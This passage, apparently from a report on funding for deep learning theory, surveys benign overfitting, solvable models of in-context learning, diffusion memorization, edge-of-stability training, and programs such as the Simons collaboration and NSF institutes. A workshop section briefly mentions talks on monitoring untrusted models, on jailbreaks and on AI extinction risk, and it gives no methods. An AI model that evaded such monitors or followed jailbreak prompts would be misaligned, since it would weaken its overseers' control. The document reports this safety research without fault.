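which matches the 2019 theorem. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is $s^2m^2\ll n\ll m$. The example with 100,000 weak directions easily meets the $\ell_2$ condition, since $s^2m=10$. But $s^2m^2$ is a million, far above 100, so the guarantee does not cover a method that favors the $\ell_\infty$ solution. Each weak direction would need a variance well below $10^{-8}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ in the example.

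Overfitting can be harmful when the solution minimizes the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. Earlier work had found benign overfitting for this norm with bell-curve inputs. Barzilai and Shamir instead used inputs that take only two values, plus or minus a constant, and an enormous number of dimensions. For some noise distributions, the error was then at least $\sigma^2\log n/9$ with probability at least 1/5, a lower bound that grows with the amount of data. On such inputs, the smallest $\ell_1$ solution effectively minimizes the largest training error, which depends on the few noisiest labels, whereas the solutions for the other norms minimize the average squared error. Whether overfitting is benign thus depends on the training method and the data as well as the number of parameters.

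### What linear models leave out

An obvious objection is that linear models don't learn features. In linear regression, the data determine the strong and weak directions before training starts, whereas a deep network can change its representation of the data as it trains.

Very wide networks behave like linear models under certain conditions, but Bartlett, Long and colleagues acknowledged that even then their theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components. The survey notes that none of its results show any benefit from making a network deeper.

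The lack of feature learning limits what these models can do. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a kernel method with between $d$ and $d^2$ examples learns only the linear part of the correct rule and treats the rest as noise. Learning the quadratic part takes more than about $d^2$ examples, the cubic part more than about $d^3$, and so on. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 entries each, and $3{,}072^2$ is about 9.4 million. If these images were spread evenly over a sphere, a kernel method could learn only a linear rule from them. Real photographs have much more structure, so kernels do better than this in practice.

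Theorists can reply that double descent and benign overfitting also occur in kernel methods and random forests, so neither requires feature learning. The survey adds a more speculative reply, that deep networks may have the same split between a simple part and a spiky part, with training determining where the split falls.

The first reply is convincing, because a single proved example refutes the claim that fitting noise always ruins predictions. Simple models can also reproduce effects first seen in large ones, as Srebro showed in 2025 for weak supervision, using models with frozen first layers. But neither reply explains why deep networks often outperform kernels. To explain that, theorists need an account of feature learning, and Belkin later worked on one using a method called recursive feature machines.

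### When new inputs differ from the training data

Like the generalization bounds, the theorem gives no guarantee under distribution shift, when new inputs come from a different source than the training data. The formulas behind it can still help identify which shifts would make predictions worse.

In the example with 100,000 weak directions, if the variance along all of them rises tenfold after training, the error added by the fitted noise rises only from 0.001 to 0.01 times $\sigma^2$. The variance would have to rise a thousandfold for this error to reach $\sigma^2$. Inputs would then be about 26 times as long as before, which a simple check would catch.

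A shift in one direction can do more harm. Suppose the correct answer depends on a single weak direction with a weight of 1. The training inputs hardly vary along it, so the model learns only about a thousandth of that weight. If the variance along this direction rises to 1, the inputs become only about 3% longer, but the model's squared error rises by about 1, as if it had failed to learn one of the strong directions at all. The 100 training examples contain almost no information about the weak direction, so a model that didn't overfit would fail too. The problem resembles Abbé's logical functions, where $x_1$ is never $-1$ in the training data.

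Benign overfitting makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples. In the example, the weights that fit the noise form a vector of length about $3.2\sigma$. A random step of length 1 in the weak directions, about a quarter of the length of a typical input, changes the prediction by only about $0.01\sigma$, but a step of the same length along that vector changes it by $3.2\sigma$. In a model that used only the five strong directions, the noise in the weights would have a length of about $0.22\sigma$. The two models have almost the same error on ordinary test data (0.051 and 0.050 times $\sigma^2$), but the one that fits the noise exactly is about 14 times as sensitive to an attack that exploits the noise in its weights.

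This calculation supports Bartlett's suggestion, at the 2021 annual meeting, that noise in the training labels may be one cause of adversarial examples. It can't be the only cause, because his theorem on networks with random weights shows that adversarial examples exist before any training.

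## The Simons collaboration on the physics of learning

In 2025 the Simons Foundation launched the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, another program on why neural networks work. Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist at Stanford, directs it. He and the other members treat AI as a complex physical system. They hope to predict what a network will do without tracking individual weights, much as physicists can predict the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism without tracking individual atoms.

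### Aims, members and money

The members want to know how large networks "learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine", as the Simons Foundation put it at the launch. They expect the answers to come from how the structure of the data, the dynamics of training and the design of the network interact.

The *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation*, the Simons Foundation's program for the group's September meeting, illustrates the range of the group's research. Michael Douglas of Harvard was to present simplified models of step-by-step reasoning in which more steps can help, make no difference or do harm, depending on the settings. Cengiz Pehlevan, also at Harvard, was to discuss how theory can make large training runs cheaper and more predictable, and how companies have adopted some of these ideas.

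The collaboration receives up to $2 million a year for four years, including overhead, or up to $8 million. The foundation may extend it for three more years, which would bring the maximum to $14 million at the same rate. A sister organization, Simons Foundation International, supplies the money, which pays for doctoral students, postdocs, travel and meetings. Each NSF–Simons team also received up to $2 million a year.

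Sources differ on the number of investigators. The OneNeuro Initiative's *Four Johns Hopkins scholars selected for Simons Foundation collaborations* (2025) gives 22. The foundation's announcement lists 17, including Ganguli, and Papageorgiou's *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI* (2025) also gives 17. The higher figure may include affiliates, who are more loosely tied to the project. A copy of the team page on eregis's blog (2026) shows six affiliates, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Split evenly among 17 investigators, the money comes to about $118,000 each per year.

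### Whether the worry about understanding is a safety motive

In the summary of his talk for the September meeting, Ganguli wrote that "alarmingly, we understand very little scientifically about how AI actually works." In Stanford's *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*, he said that the engineering was "way ahead" of the science. He also doubted, as an alignment researcher might, that developers had found the best way to give language models human values, and he described current methods as ad hoc.

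But the collaboration's stated goals are scientific understanding and "better, more efficient, and more robust AI". Robustness matters for safety, but also for any product. Lenka Zdeborová, an investigator at EPFL, gave as her reasons efficiency and discovering the laws behind the emergence of intelligence. Ganguli (2026) begins an essay in the journal *Dædalus* by contrasting physicists' deep understanding of matter with how little anyone knows about the mind.

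None of these statements gives reducing severe risks as the reason for the funding, so the program counts as mainstream. Some of its work could even worry a safety-motivated funder, because cheaper training also lets companies build more capable systems sooner. Ganguli's remarks on values show that the director of a mainstream program can share some of alignment researchers' concerns.

### A solvable model of in-context learning

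A user can show a language model a few English sentences with their Italian translations, add a new English sentence, and get its translation back, all without any change to the model's weights. This ability to pick up a task from examples in the input is called in-context learning. Like the random-label experiment with images, it raises a question about memorization: has the model learned how to infer a task from examples, or does it only recognize tasks from its training?

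In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) answered this for a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Pehlevan, later an investigator in the collaboration, conceived the project. Each input to the model is a list of $\ell$ worked examples followed by a question. Example $i$ pairs a vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, and the question is a vector $x_{\ell+1}$ whose answer is missing.

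Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers, and each answer is $y_i=w\cdot x_i$ plus a little noise. The task is the vector $w$, which stays the same within one list of examples but can differ between lists, so the model has to infer it from the examples before it can predict $y_{\ell+1}$.

The model is a simplified transformer. Transformers rely on attention, an operation in which each position in the input collects information from the others. Ordinary attention scores every pair of positions and then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the raw scores:

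$$A=Z+\frac1\ell\,VZ\,(KZ)^\top(QZ)$$

The columns of $Z$ hold the examples, with the answers in the bottom row and a zero where the missing answer belongs. $K$, $Q$ and $V$ are matrices of weights. The prediction is the number that replaces the zero. After some simplification, and apart from one extra term, it equals

$$\hat y=x_{\ell+1}^\top\,G\left(\frac1\ell\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}y_i x_i\right),$$

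where $G$ is a matrix that training has to find.

A case with $d=1$ shows why this works. Let the task be $w=3$ and the example inputs be 1, −1 and 2, so the answers are 3, −3 and 6. The products $y_ix_i$ are 3, 3 and 12, and their average is 6. The average squared input is 2, and dividing 6 by 2 gives 3, the task, so $G$ should be ½ here. In general, $G$ should correct for the typical spread of the inputs. Because $G$ is the same for every list, the estimate is rough when the examples are few and unusual, and improves as the list grows.

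### How much data the model needs

Lu and colleagues trained the model on $n$ lists, each using one of $k$ tasks that they had drawn at random beforehand. They then worked out its error as all the quantities grow together, in fixed proportions:

$$\frac{\ell}{d}=\alpha,\qquad \frac{k}{d}=\kappa,\qquad \frac{n}{d^2}=\tau$$

The number of examples in a list must grow in proportion to $d$ because the task consists of $d$ unknown numbers. The number of different tasks must also grow in proportion to $d$ because the model must learn how tasks vary in $d$ directions. The number of training lists must grow in proportion to $d^2$ because $G$ has $d^2$ entries. Doubling the length of the inputs therefore requires twice as many examples per list, twice as many tasks and four times as many lists.

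If the training fits every list exactly, the error shows double descent as $n$ increases. The peak comes at $n=d^2$, where the model has about as many weights as training lists. The formula is short when tasks are plentiful and lists are long. With a noise variance of 0.01, it gives these values:

| $n/d^2$ | Training lists if $d=100$ | Average squared error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.52 |
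| 0.9 | 9,000 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.011 |

A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1.01. So going from 9,000 lists to 9,900 would turn a fairly good model into a useless one, although a penalty on large weights flattens the peak.

### From memorizing tasks to solving new ones

To tell memorizing from real in-context learning, Lu and colleagues subtracted the model's error on its training tasks from its error on newly drawn ones. A large gap means that the model depends on having met the task before. When lists are long, training lists are plentiful and noise is low, the gap is approximately

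$$\begin{cases}1-\kappa & \text{if }\kappa<1\\ 0 & \text{if }\kappa>1.\end{cases}$$

The change at $\kappa=1$, where there are as many training tasks as input dimensions, is a phase transition, a sharp change in collective behavior like the freezing of water. With 100 input dimensions, 50 task vectors can span at most 50 directions. No training task uses the other 50, so the model learns to ignore them and misses about half of a typical new task. The gap is then about 0.5, compared with a variance of about 1 in the answers. With 100 tasks or more, the training set covers every direction, and the model can handle tasks it was not trained on. For lists of ordinary length the change is less abrupt, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$ once there are many tasks.

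Lu and colleagues compared this with a perfect memorizer, a formula that is given all the training tasks and weighs each by how well it fits the examples. No method can do better on the training tasks. But the memorizer would need a number of training tasks that grows exponentially with $d$ to do well on new tasks, so that some training task lies close to any new one. The linear model needs only about $d$ training tasks because it learns a method of estimation.

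### The check against real transformers

In 2023 Allan Raventós, Ganguli and two colleagues trained transformers on the same kind of problem and found that the transformers began to solve new tasks once the training set was diverse enough. Lu and colleagues wanted their model to explain that threshold. They also trained several networks with $d$ equal to 20, 40 and 80, including transformers with softmax attention and additional nonlinear layers.

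All the networks showed double descent. The theory predicts that the peak moves in proportion to $d^2$. The measured exponents were 2.13 and 2.08 for transformers with two and three full blocks, 1.87 for linear attention with all its weights, and 1.66 for a network with softmax attention alone. The full transformers fit the prediction well, but the softmax-only network does not. Doubling $d$ would move its peak by a factor of about 3.2 instead of the predicted 4.

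The two-block transformer also went from memorizing to solving new tasks, and the number of tasks this took again grew in line with $d$, as the theory predicted. But the gap came close to zero before $\kappa$ reached the predicted threshold of 1, so the transformer needed fewer tasks than the linear model.

Parts of the derivation rest on plausible shortcuts that Lu and colleagues supported with simulations but did not prove. They also warned that the double descent probably won't carry over to large language models, whose developers rarely repeat training data.

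### Who paid for the model

The first version appeared in May 2024, sixteen months before the collaboration began, and the acknowledgements in the February 2025 version don't mention the Simons Foundation. Lu and colleagues thank NSF for several awards, including two that supported their stays at a physics institute in California. They also thank Harvard, the Sloan Foundation, the Canadian and Ontario governments (through the Perimeter Institute) and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose gift created Harvard's Kempner Institute. The collaboration recruited people who were already doing this work, just as the NSF–Simons program had recruited people who were already studying benign overfitting.

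Research on creativity in image generators has a similar history. Mason Kamb and Ganguli's *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) acknowledges support from the Simons Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and NSF, but it came out nine months before the collaboration started. It therefore counts as work supported by the foundation, but not as a product of this program.

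### Image generators at the edge of memorizing

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. The mathematically ideal way to do this with a finite training set always ends in a copy of a training image. Real diffusion models usually produce something new, so they must fall short of the ideal in a useful way.

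Kamb and Ganguli's explanation was that the network computes each pixel using only a small patch around it, so different parts of a picture can follow different training images and form a new combination. Their formula predicted the picture that a small trained network would produce from a given noise pattern, with a typical $r^2$ of about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, worked out when a diffusion model starts copying its training images. Their model computes each pixel by estimating which training image a noisy patch came from. It copies if the patch carries more information about the image than is needed to single out one training image, which is the logarithm of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this is about 15.6 bits.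 If a patch carries 10 bits, about 50 candidates remain and the model averages over them, while 20 bits are enough to identify the image, so the model copies the pixel from it.

As the noise clears, a patch of any given size reveals more, so the patches have to shrink to prevent copying. Hunt and colleagues found that trained networks follow this boundary closely and generate images "near the edge of memorization". They tested larger networks than Kamb and Ganguli had, including diffusion transformers, on four image collections. The match with the theory peaked at an $r^2$ of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined, so the theory describes networks early in training better than finished ones.

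### Whether solvable models are too simple

One objection to this kind of work is that a result about a simplified model may be true only of that model. The linear model, for example, has random inputs with no structure, linear tasks, and a single layer of attention that lacks most of what makes a transformer powerful. The organizers of the 2026 ICLR workshop raised the same objection to theorems in general.

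Physicists reply that a simplified model should get a few large-scale facts right, such as how quantities scale and where behavior changes abruptly, and that experiments can check whether it does. Lu and colleagues say researchers must understand controlled tasks before they can explain how in-context learning arises from natural data. They also point to universality. In certain regression problems, the error depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs, so random numbers with the same mean and covariance give the same error as real data. Other researchers are relaxing the model's assumptions. *In-context classification* (2026) deals with sorting inputs into classes, and *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026) deals with inputs that depend on one another, as words in a text do.

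A better reply is a theory that makes predictions about real text. Language models improve with more training data along a fairly regular curve, called a scaling law, and engineers measure its steepness by experiment. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted this steepness from two properties of the text. Ganguli and his fellow investigator Matthieu Wyart co-wrote the paper, and the meeting program presents the theory as a result of the collaboration.

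The argument takes three steps. The correlation between two words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words) weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a text of $P$ words, chance produces spurious correlations of about $1/\sqrt P$, so a model can learn from words only up to the distance where the real correlation sinks to that level:

$$n^*\approx P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

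Finally, the next word is harder to predict from $n$ earlier words than from all of them, by an amount that falls as $n^{-\gamma}$. Substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives an avoidable loss that falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma$ at about 0.325 for a collection of short children's-style stories. If $\beta$ were 1, a hundred times as much text would let the model use words ten times as far back, and the avoidable loss would fall by a factor of about 2.1. The predictions matched the curves of two types of transformer that the researchers trained from scratch on the stories and on Wikipedia articles.

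This answers the objection that the theory only covers invented data, with two qualifications. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained transformers because counting long word sequences directly is not feasible, so the prediction is not fully independent of the networks it describes. They also assume that a network quickly learns whatever it is able to learn, which they expect not to hold for shallow networks and kernel methods.

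For alignment research, the conditions of the test matter more than the simplicity of the linear model. The experiments drew new tasks and inputs from the same random sources as in training. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett, the director of the Berkeley-led team, who found that linear transformers fail when the inputs in the prompt vary differently from those in training. In the one-dimensional example, doubling the inputs to 2, −2 and 4 raises the average product from 6 to 24, but training has fixed $G$ at ½, so the model estimates the task as 12 when it is still 3. A model that can solve tasks it has never met can therefore still be wrong by a factor of four when the inputs double.

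## The Simons Institute and other residential theory programs

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, part of the University of California, Berkeley, brings researchers to campus for a summer or a semester and mostly lets them choose what they work on. It is easy to confuse with two organizations in New York, the Simons Foundation and the Flatiron Institute. The foundation is a private funder whose money made the Simons Institute possible and paid for half of the NSF–Simons program. The Flatiron Institute is the foundation's own research center, where scientists hold staff jobs in fields such as computational mathematics and neuroscience.

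### What a residential program pays for

The institute runs two programs each semester and several more in the summer, with about 80 people in each, according to The Daily Californian's *A game changer* (2023). Senior researchers come as visitors, and younger ones can apply for fellowships. The Simons Institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowship*, the call for a 2018 program on the brain, invited applications from scientists within six years of their PhD, including those who already had a postdoc elsewhere. Programs include tutorials and workshops, and the institute posts recordings of the talks online.

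Unscheduled time at the Simons Institute may matter more than the talks. *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade* (2020), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, recalls a one-week stay during which the writer avoided the workshops on purpose. The post argues that the institute is at its best when strong researchers "just talk, work and socialize together", though it doesn't mention any research that came out of that week.

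The Simons Foundation launched the institute with $60 million (Yang, 2012, *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*). Over a decade, that came to about $6 million a year, compared with about $4 million a year for the two NSF–Simons teams together, but it covered all of theoretical computer science, not just deep learning. In 2020 the foundation promised another $35.5 million for 2022 to 2032. In 2023 Simons Foundation International gave $40 million and offered to match a further $25 million from other donors. The Daily Californian's report on the 2023 gift doesn't mention the 2020 grant, so the newer gift may have added to it or partly replaced it.

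With two programs a semester, about 320 people take part each year, not counting the summer. The founding grant therefore came to less than $19,000 per participant. This is well below a professor's pay for a semester, so much of the visitors' salaries must have come from elsewhere.

### From generalization to language models

The institute's first program on the subject, Foundations of Deep Learning, ran in the summer of 2019. It opened with four days of tutorials, listed in Nuit Blanche's *Saturday Morning Videos* (2019). Peter Bartlett and Alexander Rakhlin gave three on generalization, and Matus Telgarsky gave one on which functions a network can represent. A year later Bartlett and Rakhlin were both on the Berkeley-led NSF–Simons team.

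*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) was one of the papers that came out of that summer. It examines whether two copies of a network, trained from the same starting point on data in different orders, reach solutions connected by a straight line of equally good solutions. Two of its authors, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, did part of the work while attending the program. The acknowledgements also list IBM, Google, MIT, two US defense agencies and two Canadian funders.

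In the fall of 2024 the institute returned to the subject with a program called Modern Paradigms in Generalization. Samuel Schapiro, a University of Illinois student who works on models whose data change gradually after training, planned to spend the semester at the institute. Andrej Risteski and Yuchen Li wrote part of *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) while visiting the institute around this time, though they don't say which program they visited for. They studied how much a second system that checks partial drafts can reduce the number of attempts a language model needs. They thank the Simons Foundation and Google for paying for visitors' computing.

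The institute devoted a special year in 2024–2025 to large language models and transformers. IVADO, an AI research consortium based in Montreal, co-organized the spring part. IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* lists eight organizers, including Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Boaz Barak, Yejin Choi and Umesh Vazirani. They asked how to make the computation needed for training grow almost in proportion to input length, rather than much faster, and whether scaling laws can explain why complex skills emerge in large models. They also expected alignment, trust and security to "play a central role" in how these models affect society.

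*Let Me Think!* (2025) grew out of work that four of its five authors began while visiting the institute. It shows that on some problems, one long chain of reasoning can do what would otherwise take exponentially many short attempts. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), a paper on feature learning, also dates partly from the special year. Both papers acknowledge the Berkeley-led NSF–Simons award as well as the institute.

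The 2026 ICLR workshop that the Simons Foundation helped fund lasted one day and took place in Rio de Janeiro. Three of its eight organizers worked at the Flatiron Institute.

### The 2025 workshop on safety guarantees

The last of the special year's three spring workshops, Safety-Guaranteed LLMs (large language models), took place from April 14 to 18, 2025. Bengio, Vazirani, Siva Reddy and Sasha Rush organized it. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* describes the workshop's flavor as "futuristic" and its subject as how to keep a superintelligent system safe and aligned with people.

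The agenda lists 23 speakers. Most were academics, including six affiliated with IVADO, but Ethan Perez came from the AI company Anthropic, and Barak worked at both OpenAI and Harvard. Speakers from AI safety organizations included Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Daniel Murfet of Timaeus and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center.

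Some of the talks were about systems already in use. Perez spoke about using monitors to control a model that its developers don't trust, and Reddy discussed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Others were closer to theory. Irving asked whether scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, could have a mathematical guarantee. Murfet discussed singular learning theory, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had used in their worked example. Michael Cohen of Berkeley assessed the risk that advanced AI agents would cause human extinction.

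Goldwasser, a cryptographer, spoke about what cryptography can contribute. Cryptographers prove that a system will withstand any attacker with limited computing power. Such a guarantee is closer to what a safety researcher wants than a bound on average error. But cryptographers design their systems so that a proof is possible, and nobody designs the computations inside a trained network.

The institute hosted the workshop, and IVADO sponsored 32 professors and students from Canada. IVADO's standard travel grant was 3,000 Canadian dollars per workshop, so if all 32 received one, the grants totaled 96,000 Canadian dollars. IVADO lists the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, a government program, as a partner for the semester.

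Participants told IVADO that safety measures have to continue after training, with oversight of models in use, and that simple human preference ratings are not enough for alignment. They also discussed what can go wrong when several AI agents negotiate or compete. Members of the public interrupted a talk to demand a complete stop to AI development. The source for these discussions is IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025), a co-host's account of themes and impressions that doesn't list any results or new projects from the week.

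So a mainstream institute held a meeting whose stated purpose would suit a safety-motivated funder. The special year as a whole still had the scientific goal of understanding transformers and language models "through a wide lens". A residential program can easily include such a week because its organizers set the topics, whereas the NSF–Simons teams had five-year plans to carry out.

### Princeton and Harvard

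The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a special year on theoretical machine learning in 2019–2020. Its schedule for an October 2019 workshop lists a talk on generalization bounds by Dziugaite, with the Simons Institute as her affiliation. A small group of people was apparently moving between the same few institutes.

Harvard's Kempner Institute is more like the Flatiron Institute, since it supports researchers over a longer period. *Let Me Think!* has an author who had Kempner funding and began the project as a visitor at the Berkeley institute, which brought the collaborators together.

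### The edge of stability

Jeremy Cohen, a keynote speaker at the 2026 ICLR workshop, has spent several years studying why training with gradient descent works at step sizes that, according to the standard theory, should make it fail. He began this work at Carnegie Mellon University and later also pursued it at the Flatiron Institute.

Picture the loss as a valley and the weights as a point on its side. In one dimension, a valley with curvature $S$ has the loss $\tfrac12 Sx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom. Its slope is $Sx$, so a step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

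$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta S)\,x_t.$$

If $S$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor in brackets is below $-1$. Each step then jumps across the valley and lands higher up the other side. With $\eta=0.01$ the threshold is 200, and a point that starts at distance 1 moves as follows:

| Curvature $S$ | Factor per step | Distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
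| 210 | −1.1 | 6.7 |

A network's loss surface has one dimension for each weight, and it curves differently along each direction. Theorists call the largest curvature at a point the sharpness. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The natural assumption was that training succeeds because the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during training and found otherwise in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images for every step. The sharpness rose steadily, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. At a step size of 0.01 it reached 200, and the weights began to oscillate more and more widely, as the theory predicts. About 215 steps later the loss jumped, but it then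 resumed falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above it. When the researchers cut the step size in a similar run from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only when gradient descent was back at the edge of stability.

They found the same behavior across a range of architectures and tasks. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the sharpness still settles at a threshold, but the threshold is different. For one standard form of momentum, it is $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, where $\beta$ is the share carried over, so $\beta=0.9$ and $\eta=0.01$ give a threshold of 380.

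An engineer could avoid the edge with small enough steps, but training would be very slow. For VGG, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with steps close to zero, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. The step size would have to be under 0.0009 to stay below the threshold throughout.

Progressive sharpening weakens as networks get wider. It disappears in the infinite-width limit where a network behaves like a kernel method, because the curvature hardly changes during training. Theorists who study only that limit would therefore not observe the edge of stability.

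### Central flows

Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why gradient descent doesn't fly apart. Suppose the weights are bouncing across a valley, at a distance $x$ from a point $\bar\theta$ in the middle, along the direction $u$ in which the loss curves most. The gradient is then approximately

$$\nabla L(\bar\theta+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar\theta)+x\,S(\bar\theta)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

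The first term is the ordinary downhill pull. The second causes the bouncing, but it cancels over time because it changes sign from one side of the valley to the other. The third does not cancel, because $x^2$ is positive on both sides. It pushes the weights toward regions of lower sharpness, and the push grows with the size of the bounces. Once the sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, the bounces shrink, the push fades, and progressive sharpening takes over again. Earlier analyses usually stopped at the second term and so left out this feedback.

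It is hard to follow every bounce, especially when the weights bounce in several directions at once and the motion becomes chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged the bounces out instead. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, the smoothed path with one bouncing direction follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right].$$

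They did not have to work out $\sigma^2$ from the bounces. They knew from experiments that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, and only one value of $\sigma^2$ keeps it there:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\,\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. In an example with two weights, the downhill direction $-\nabla L$ is $(3,1)$ and the sharpness rises along the second weight, with $\nabla S=(0,2)$. The formula gives $\sigma^2=2\cdot2/4=1$, and the weights move along $(3,0)$. The bouncing has removed exactly the part of the motion that would have raised the sharpness. The loss still falls, at nine-tenths of its unrestricted speed. This is why training makes progress in the long run even while the measured loss jumps up and down.

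Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the equation on practical neural networks. In one run, a vision transformer reached the edge after about 2,900 steps. From then on, gradient descent moved steadily away from the path predicted by the usual smooth approximation but stayed close to the central flow. The equation also predicted the size of the bounces. A version for RMSProp, a relative of the widely used Adam method, shows that RMSProp steers toward regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

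The theory rests on an informal derivation and experiments. It assumes that every step uses the whole training set. In ordinary training, which uses small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value. No one knows why progressive sharpening happens. Work on the subject continues in papers such as *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026), which draws on the mathematics of abrupt changes in a system's behavior.

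Many solutions fit the training data, and alignment researchers are interested in predicting which one gradient descent will reach. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly did not claim that sharpness affects generalization, let alone a model's aims.

### Evidence that convening works

The first edge of stability paper came from Carnegie Mellon and two companies. The central flows paper lists Cohen's affiliations as Carnegie Mellon and the Flatiron Institute. Flatiron can fairly claim to have supported a researcher who was already well into the problem, but nobody can say how the work would have gone without it. The effect of a residential program is even harder to judge, because a visit lasts a few months and the useful part may be a conversation that nobody writes down.

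Acknowledgements usually show only that a visit took place during a project and sometimes, as with *Let Me Think!*, that the project began at the institute. The institute also selects people who were likely to write good papers anyway. Its leaders point to testimonials. Venkatesan Guruswami, its interim director in 2023, told The Daily Californian that for many researchers the chance to work without distraction had been "transformational".

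The most specific testimony comes from *The geometry of the deep linear network* (2024), by a mathematician who studies dynamical systems and describes himself as no expert in deep learning. A deep linear network has no nonlinear functions between its layers, which makes its training easier to analyze. He writes that Sanjeev Arora introduced him to this model at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2019, and also to Nadav Cohen, who became his co-author. This is one person's recollection. To learn how often visits lead to new topics and collaborations, a funder would have to follow visitors for years and compare them with similar applicants whom the institute narrowly turned down.

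## NSF's AI institutes and smaller theory grants

NSF's National AI Research Institutes bring together researchers from several universities for about five years, compared with a few months for a visit to the Simons Institute. NSF expects the institutes to produce applications as well as theory. It also supports deep learning theory through much smaller three-year grants.

### What an AI institute is

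NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call for new institutes, offered each one $16 million to $20 million over four or five years, or about $4 million a year. That is twice the most that either NSF–Simons team could receive. NSF funds the institutes through cooperative agreements rather than grants.

Each institute does two kinds of research. Foundational research develops theory and methods that don't depend on any one application. Use-inspired research starts from a practical problem, such as reading medical scans, and should produce new ideas about AI as well as a solution. NSF warned that a proposal without a clear plan for ambitious foundational research would probably not qualify. An institute can meet this condition by inventing new methods, so foundational research covers much more than deep learning theory.

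NSF launched its first AI institutes in 2020. It put more than $100 million over five years into that round, according to *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes*, a notice in the trade magazine Adhesives & Sealants Industry.

### The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning

The University of Texas at Austin has led the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), one of the 2020 institutes, from the start. Adam Klivans, a computer scientist at Austin, directs IFML. Its researchers also come from ten other institutions, including Stanford, the University of Washington and Microsoft Research.

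Some of the institute's best-known early work was practical, including contributions to OpenCLIP and DataComp, tools for models that connect images with text. The institute's overview of its first phase, *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML)*, covers bias in image models, protein engineering, agents that navigate by sight and sound, and faster MRI scans. The overview was meant to highlight applications, so it probably understates how much theory the institute did.

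In 2025 NSF renewed IFML as part of a $100 million round with Capital One and Intel. The round paid for five institutes and a hub that connects the network. NSF's stated reasons were American leadership in AI, economic competitiveness and worker training. *UT to Lead the Next Gen of AI* (Davidson, 2025) counts IFML among five institutes that won renewed funding, but in its announcement NSF identifies only three of the five as members of the 2020 group.

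UT Austin's share is $20 million over five years, according to UT Austin News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability*. NSF had committed much less when the new phase began. Its award record, *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning*, shows an initial $3.5 million that had grown to $6.5 million, about a third of the total, by September 2025. The agreement runs until September 2030.

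The new plan is mostly about generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other data. It has four parts:

- Better algorithms for training and running large models, including methods that use more information than the slope of the loss.
- A mathematical theory of how to adapt a large general-purpose model to a new field with as little extra data and computing as possible.
- Diffusion models that learn without memorizing, and that can reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements.
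- Robustness and safety when new data differ from the training data.

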